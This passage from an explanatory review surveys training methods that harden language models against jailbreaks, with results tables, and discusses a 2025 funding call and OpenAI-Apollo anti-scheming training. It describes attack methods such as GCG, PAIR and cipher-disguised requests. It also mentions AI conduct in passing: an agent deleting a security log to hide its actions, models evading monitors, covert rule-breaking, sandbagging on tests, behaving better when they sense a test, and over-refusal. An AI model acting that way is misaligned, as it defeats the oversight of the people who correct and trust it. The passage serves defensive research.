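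| Harmless but alarming requests answered, per cent | 97.2 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Passes through the network | – | 2 | 22 | 22 | 2.5 |

ReFAT was about as robust as CAT and LAT against the text attacks, for roughly a ninth of the computation. R2D2 needed 2,572 passes and did worse on all three attacks. The large gap in the third row is less impressive because ReFAT trains on exactly that intervention, but LAT did give little protection against it. The LAT figures come from a model released by Sheshadri and colleagues, which was trained on different data. Attack success rates are comparable only within one table, because papers use different requests and judges. Zou and colleagues, for example, measured 44.5 per cent for GCG on the original Llama-3.

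On Mistral-7B, ReFAT cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 63.5 to 16.6 per cent and that of PAIR attacks from 69.7 to 21.8 per cent. The share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 88.4 per cent with either ReFAT or plain refusal training, and was 80 per cent after R2D2. With no attack, however, the ReFAT version of Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 7.6 per cent of requests, compared with 4.9 per cent after refusal training.

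### Activation consistency training

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Such a model may recognise a request as harmful and then talk itself into complying. In May 2026, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tried to fix the decision before the reasoning starts. Irpan and colleagues had introduced the method, activation consistency training (ACT), in 2025. It takes a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it, and trains the model to have the same activations on both:

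$$L = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{disguised}})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

The sum runs over every layer ℓ and the last few tokens t, usually about six. These tokens are the same in both prompts because they only mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. A second term does the same for undisguised harmless requests, to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

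Rerouting pushes activations on harmful text away from their old position without specifying where they should go. ACT trains the model to match its activations on a disguised request to those on the plain version, which it normally refuses. ACT also needs no harmful answers to train on, but it does need about 100 disguised requests that work on each model, so somebody has to find successful attacks first. If a model complies with the plain request, matching its activations will not teach it to refuse the disguised one.

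Shah and colleagues compared ACT with a method that instead trains the model's outputs, so that the model gives the same reasoning and answer to both versions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, and gave each attacker 40 attempts per request.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Output training | ACT | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
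| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 15 | 0 | 75.9 | 70.1 |

These are strong results against an attacker that adapts to the defence, but ACT also lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, while output training lowered them by at most 2.4.

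The refusals did seem to originate before the reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with one that argued for complying, the ACT models still refused at least 98 per cent of the jailbreaks. Most of the models with output training followed the substituted reasoning.

ACT was much less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a document that the model reads. A similar trained attacker succeeded on 37 to 96 per cent of prompt-injection tasks, depending on the model. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who have the model's weights, so their results don't show whether ACT would withstand the embedding-space attack that defeated circuit breakers.

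### Whether one direction is enough

ReFAT is based on the assumption that attacks on refusal mostly target one direction, but its failures suggest that this assumption has limits. Yu and colleagues found that GCG could still jailbreak the trained Llama-3 with prompts that led it to answer in Italian or slang. They had calculated the direction from instructions in standard English, and it apparently did not cover how the model represents harm in other kinds of language. They suggested using a more varied set of requests, which might produce a better direction or show that several directions are needed.

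Shah and colleagues looked for a single direction in their reasoning models by averaging the difference in activations between each ACT model and its original. In Qwen3-8B, adding this vector to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made it comply. At the highest strength the two models almost swapped behaviour, but the original also refused about 21 per cent of harmless requests. The smaller Qwen3 model behaved similarly. In the other three models the vector had only part of the effect, and Shah and colleagues found no strength at which behaviour switched cleanly, though they think better tuning might help. They also cite Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a direction for caution in a DeepSeek reasoning model emerges during the chain of thought. A direction calculated at the end of the prompt, as in ReFAT, could miss it.

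Assogba and colleagues' defence moves a model's activations in one fixed direction. They found the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The defence shifts the features that jailbreaks change most. It often had to shift tens or hundreds of them to work well, but the shifts add up to one vector that the defender can add to the activations. On all four models, this vector gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than one they obtained by plain averaging. So even where one direction is enough, a difference of means may not be the best way to find it.

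## What the 2025 call asked for and what followed

Latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breakers were both less than a year old when the call came out in early 2025. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, with applications due by 15 April. It starred eight of the 21 research areas as favourites, including alternatives to adversarial training. For that area it named three promising lines of work: LAT and similar methods, circuit breakers, and deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of its developer's rules and reasons about them before it answers.

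Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, welcomed the call but was sad that it put so little emphasis on alignment, or research on building systems that do what their developers intended. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Shah called alternatives to adversarial training the "main area that seems directly relevant to alignment" and thought most of the other areas looked like evaluation, or basic science that might be useful later.

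In reply, Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, questioned the kinds of alignment work that Shah wanted to add. He suggested, with low confidence, that developers will adopt a safety method without encouragement if it also makes their models more capable, but may otherwise ignore it unless there is strong evidence that it reduces risk. He later withdrew part of this view. He was discussing other methods, such as training models through debate, but his concern also applies to robustness training, which often causes over-refusal.

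### One model, with no monitor

The call's one firm requirement is that a project must improve the worst-case behaviour of a single model. A filter on the model's inputs or a second model that monitors its outputs does not count. Open Philanthropy saw value in such monitors and hoped to fund work on them under another heading. But monitors have flaws, and human attackers or the model itself might work out how to evade them. For this call, Open Philanthropy wanted models that "never try to violate the rules in the first place".

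There is also a good case for relying on separate classifiers, because developers can retrain them when a new attack appears without changing the model and risking its other abilities. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though running the system took 23.7 per cent more computation.

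Two imperfect defences can also combine into a fairly strong one. Suppose a model complies with 10 per cent of attacks, and a classifier misses 5 per cent of the harmful answers. If they fail independently, 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed. A determined attacker will look for inputs that beat both, so the real figure would be higher. But determined attackers also beat single-model defences, as Nasr and colleagues showed with circuit breakers.

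Open Philanthropy's argument against monitors is strongest for a model that is trying to break the rules. Such a model could learn what the monitor detects and then misbehave in ways the monitor would miss. The argument is weaker for ordinary misuse by people.

### Competent violations and the bomb-making example

Among eligible projects, the funder preferred those aimed at competent violations, meaning skilled, goal-directed rule-breaking. Suppose an agent working on a company's computers deletes the security log. If it mistook the log for a temporary file, it made an error that more capable models should make less often. If it deleted the log to hide something it had done, and does the same when the log has another name, it is pursuing a goal. Greater capability will not fix that and could make it worse. The funder also thought it might be easier to rule out competent violations than to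 rule out all failures.

Most tests of LAT and circuit breakers count an attack as successful when the model gives a harmful answer instead of refusing. This is a looser standard, because a harmful answer need not involve pursuing a goal over many steps. Zou and colleagues' tests of harmful function calls come closer to measuring that behavior, but the call asked for more work with agents.

The call's example of a narrow target is a model that never helps anyone make a bomb. Wang, Hughes and colleagues had studied this problem in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), on the theory that forbidding one well-defined thing should be easier than forbidding everything harmful. Safety training, adversarial training and ordinary classifiers on inputs and outputs all failed to solve it fully. The best defence they found was a classifier that read the whole conversation, but that also failed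 in some cases, and it would not have met the call's requirement because it was a monitor. The funder's first suggested project was to get the same result from the model alone.

The funder also preferred methods that, like LAT and circuit breakers, do not search over inputs, because a thorough search for every class of input that triggers bad behaviour may eventually become infeasible. It was "most excited" about methods that avoid input search but remained open to methods that use it.

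### Deliberative alignment

Ordinary safety training shows a model many examples of good and bad answers, from which it must infer the rules. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to teach the rules directly. The researchers started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They gave it requests that raised safety questions, with the relevant rules in the prompt, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also had the rules, filtered out the poor examples.

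They then deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what was left. The reasoning in these examples still referred to the rules, so the model had to learn to recall them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the second model scored new answers against the rules. The method needed people to write the rules, but not to write or label the answers.

OpenAI was already using the method in its commercial o-series reasoning models when the call came out. In one published example, a user disguises a request for help in evading the police with a simple cipher. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the trick, recalls the policy on illegal activity and refuses. OpenAI compared its o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. OpenAI reported that o1 improved on both, whereas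 robustness training usually makes models better at resisting jailbreaks but worse at handling harmless requests. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from learning the rules, because o1 also reasoned at greater length than the other models.

The method leaves the decision to the chain of thought, which is the weakness that activation consistency training tries to avoid.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, later tried deliberative alignment on behaviour much closer to competent violations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they taught the models o3 and o4-mini rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per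 cent for o4-mini.

These are large reductions, but the models often recognised that they were being tested and mentioned it in their reasoning. Further experiments showed that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the models believing they are in a test, and they might behave worse in ordinary use.

### Which activations are realistic

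Most of the technical detail in the call concerns the perturbation bound in LAT. The bound allows some activations that no real text would produce, and training on them can make the model needlessly cautious. A real but unusual input could also produce an activation far outside the bound. Open Philanthropy thought this especially likely for the most important inputs, those that cause rare and egregious behaviour.

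Part of the trouble is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Let δ_j be the distance the adversary moves along direction j, and let σ_j be the standard deviation of real activations in that direction. The usual bound is a ball, and the call suggests an ellipsoid as one alternative:

$$\text{ball:}\quad \sum_j \delta_j^2 \le \epsilon^2 \qquad\qquad \text{ellipsoid:}\quad \sum_j \left(\frac{\delta_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

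Suppose real inputs vary in only two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A ball of radius 1 lets the adversary move up to 1 in either direction, which is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first and ten standard deviations in the second. An ellipsoid with ε = 1 lets the adversary move up to 10 in the first direction or 0.1 in the second, which is one standard deviation in each case.

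Sheshadri and colleagues had already tried something similar. They perturbed activations in a whitened space, where directions are rescaled so that real activations vary equally in all of them. A ball in this space is an ellipsoid in the original one.

An ellipsoid still allows every combination of movements within its limits. If real activations fall into separate clusters, it will include the empty space between them. The funder also suggested applying the bound to the features of a sparse autoencoder. The adversary could then change only a few features at a time, for instance by switching on the one for legal language and off the one for English. This should keep the result closer to something a text could produce, provided the autoencoder describes the activations well. Some features never occur together, though, so the funder proposed adding statistics on which ones do.

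In 2026 the funder paid for a project on this problem. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* announces $371,000 for work from March 2026 to July 2027 with Stephen Casper of MIT, who led one of the first LAT studies. Li and Gal plan new constraints that keep the adversary to "reachable" representations, those that a real input could produce. They hope to let the adversary move further from known harmful prompts while reducing the excessive refusals caused by training on unreachable representations. The announcement does not connect the grant with the 2025 call, although the plan closely matches one of the call's suggested projects.

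Reachability will need a loose definition. The number of texts of a given maximum length is finite, but perturbations can vary continuously, so almost no perturbed activation exactly matches one that a text would produce. In practice, the aim has to be perturbed activations close enough to real ones that the model processes them in the same way.

### Distributional adversarial training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, took a different route to realistic examples by going back to generating text. Their starting point was that hardened models can resist an elaborate attack but still fail when someone rephrases the request in the past tense or translates it. In their view, CAT and LAT search thoroughly around each training prompt but start from too few kinds of prompt.

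Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), gets more varied prompts from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can continue a prompt but can't easily work backwards from an answer. A diffusion language model fills in missing text anywhere. Hu and colleagues fixed the opening of a harmful answer and had the model fill in prompts that might have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best, for 1,600 in all. Then they ran CAT on those prompts:

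$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y,\;x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here y is a harmful answer, x is a prompt that the diffusion model p_diff generated for it, δ is a perturbation of the prompt's embeddings and r is a refusal. The last term preserves ordinary behaviour, as in LAT. Hu and colleagues set the perturbation bound so high that it had no effect and limited the adversary only by the number of steps it could take. DAT therefore does not address whether the perturbations are realistic and relies on the prompts for realism.

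They also proved a bound on how far the loss on generated prompts can differ from the loss on real ones:

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\eta$$

Each R is an average of worst-case losses, M is the largest possible loss, and η measures how much the distribution of generated prompts differs from that of real prompts for the same harmful answers. If M is 5 and η is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. The result explains why a better generator should help, but it gives no guarantee for an actual model, because calculating η requires the true distribution of harmful prompts, which nobody knows.

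The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. MixAT, by Dékány and colleagues, trains on a mixture of text attacks and embedding perturbations. Best-of-N tries 1,000 random alterations of a prompt, such as scrambled letters, and the diffusion attack tries 1,024 generated prompts. An attack counts as successful if any of its attempts succeeds.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | CAT | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT | DAT |
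|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success, per cent | 39 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| PAIR success, per cent | 30 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Best-of-N success, per cent | 99 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 2 | 0 |
| Request repeated 1,000 times, per cent | 33 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Diffusion attack success, per cent | 98 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 77 | 32 |
| At least one attack succeeded, per cent | 100 | 88 | 94 | 94 | 77 | 36 |
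| Score for answering harmless requests | 0.660 | 0.464 | 0.444 | 0.672 | 0.456 | 0.464 |
| MMLU score, per cent | 63.8 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 63.9 |

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack, which uses the same method that generated DAT's training prompts. The other four attacks together succeeded on at most 17 of the 100 requests against CAT and at most 18 against DAT, so without the diffusion attack the two methods would look about equally robust. The test is still informative because its requests and the training behaviours came from different collections, but it doesn't show how DAT would fare against natural-sounding prompts from another source, such as experienced human testers.

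The diffusion attack nonetheless exposes a weakness in the older defences. It generates prompts without optimising them against a particular model's weights, and prompts that Hu and colleagues generated to attack the original Llama-3 also worked on the LAT and circuit-breaker versions. Those defences had made the model hard to attack with GCG and PAIR but left it vulnerable to suitably worded text.

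Both parts of DAT seem necessary. When Hu and colleagues trained on the generated prompts without perturbing the embeddings, the diffusion attack succeeded on only 23 per cent of requests, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88 per cent. Variety in the prompts also helped. In a separate comparison, using 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of one cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54 to 22 per cent. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective gave much less protection, so a developer using DAT still has to find prompts that work against the model. Sampling from a diffusion model makes this search easier, but Open Philanthropy had hoped to avoid it.

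DAT also worsened over-refusal. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the Llama model's score fell from 0.660 to 0.464. CAT produced the same fall, so the generated prompts probably did not cause it. The circuit-breaker model scored higher than the original, but its training had included XSTest. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18 per cent of requests after DAT, compared with 93 per cent after CAT. However, DAT lowered that model's XSTest score from 0.748 to 0.464, while CAT lowered it to 0.544. Hu and colleagues could make the Llama model more willing to answer by adjusting the training. When its helpfulness was close to the original model's, it was about as robust to the diffusion attack as earlier adversarially trained models.
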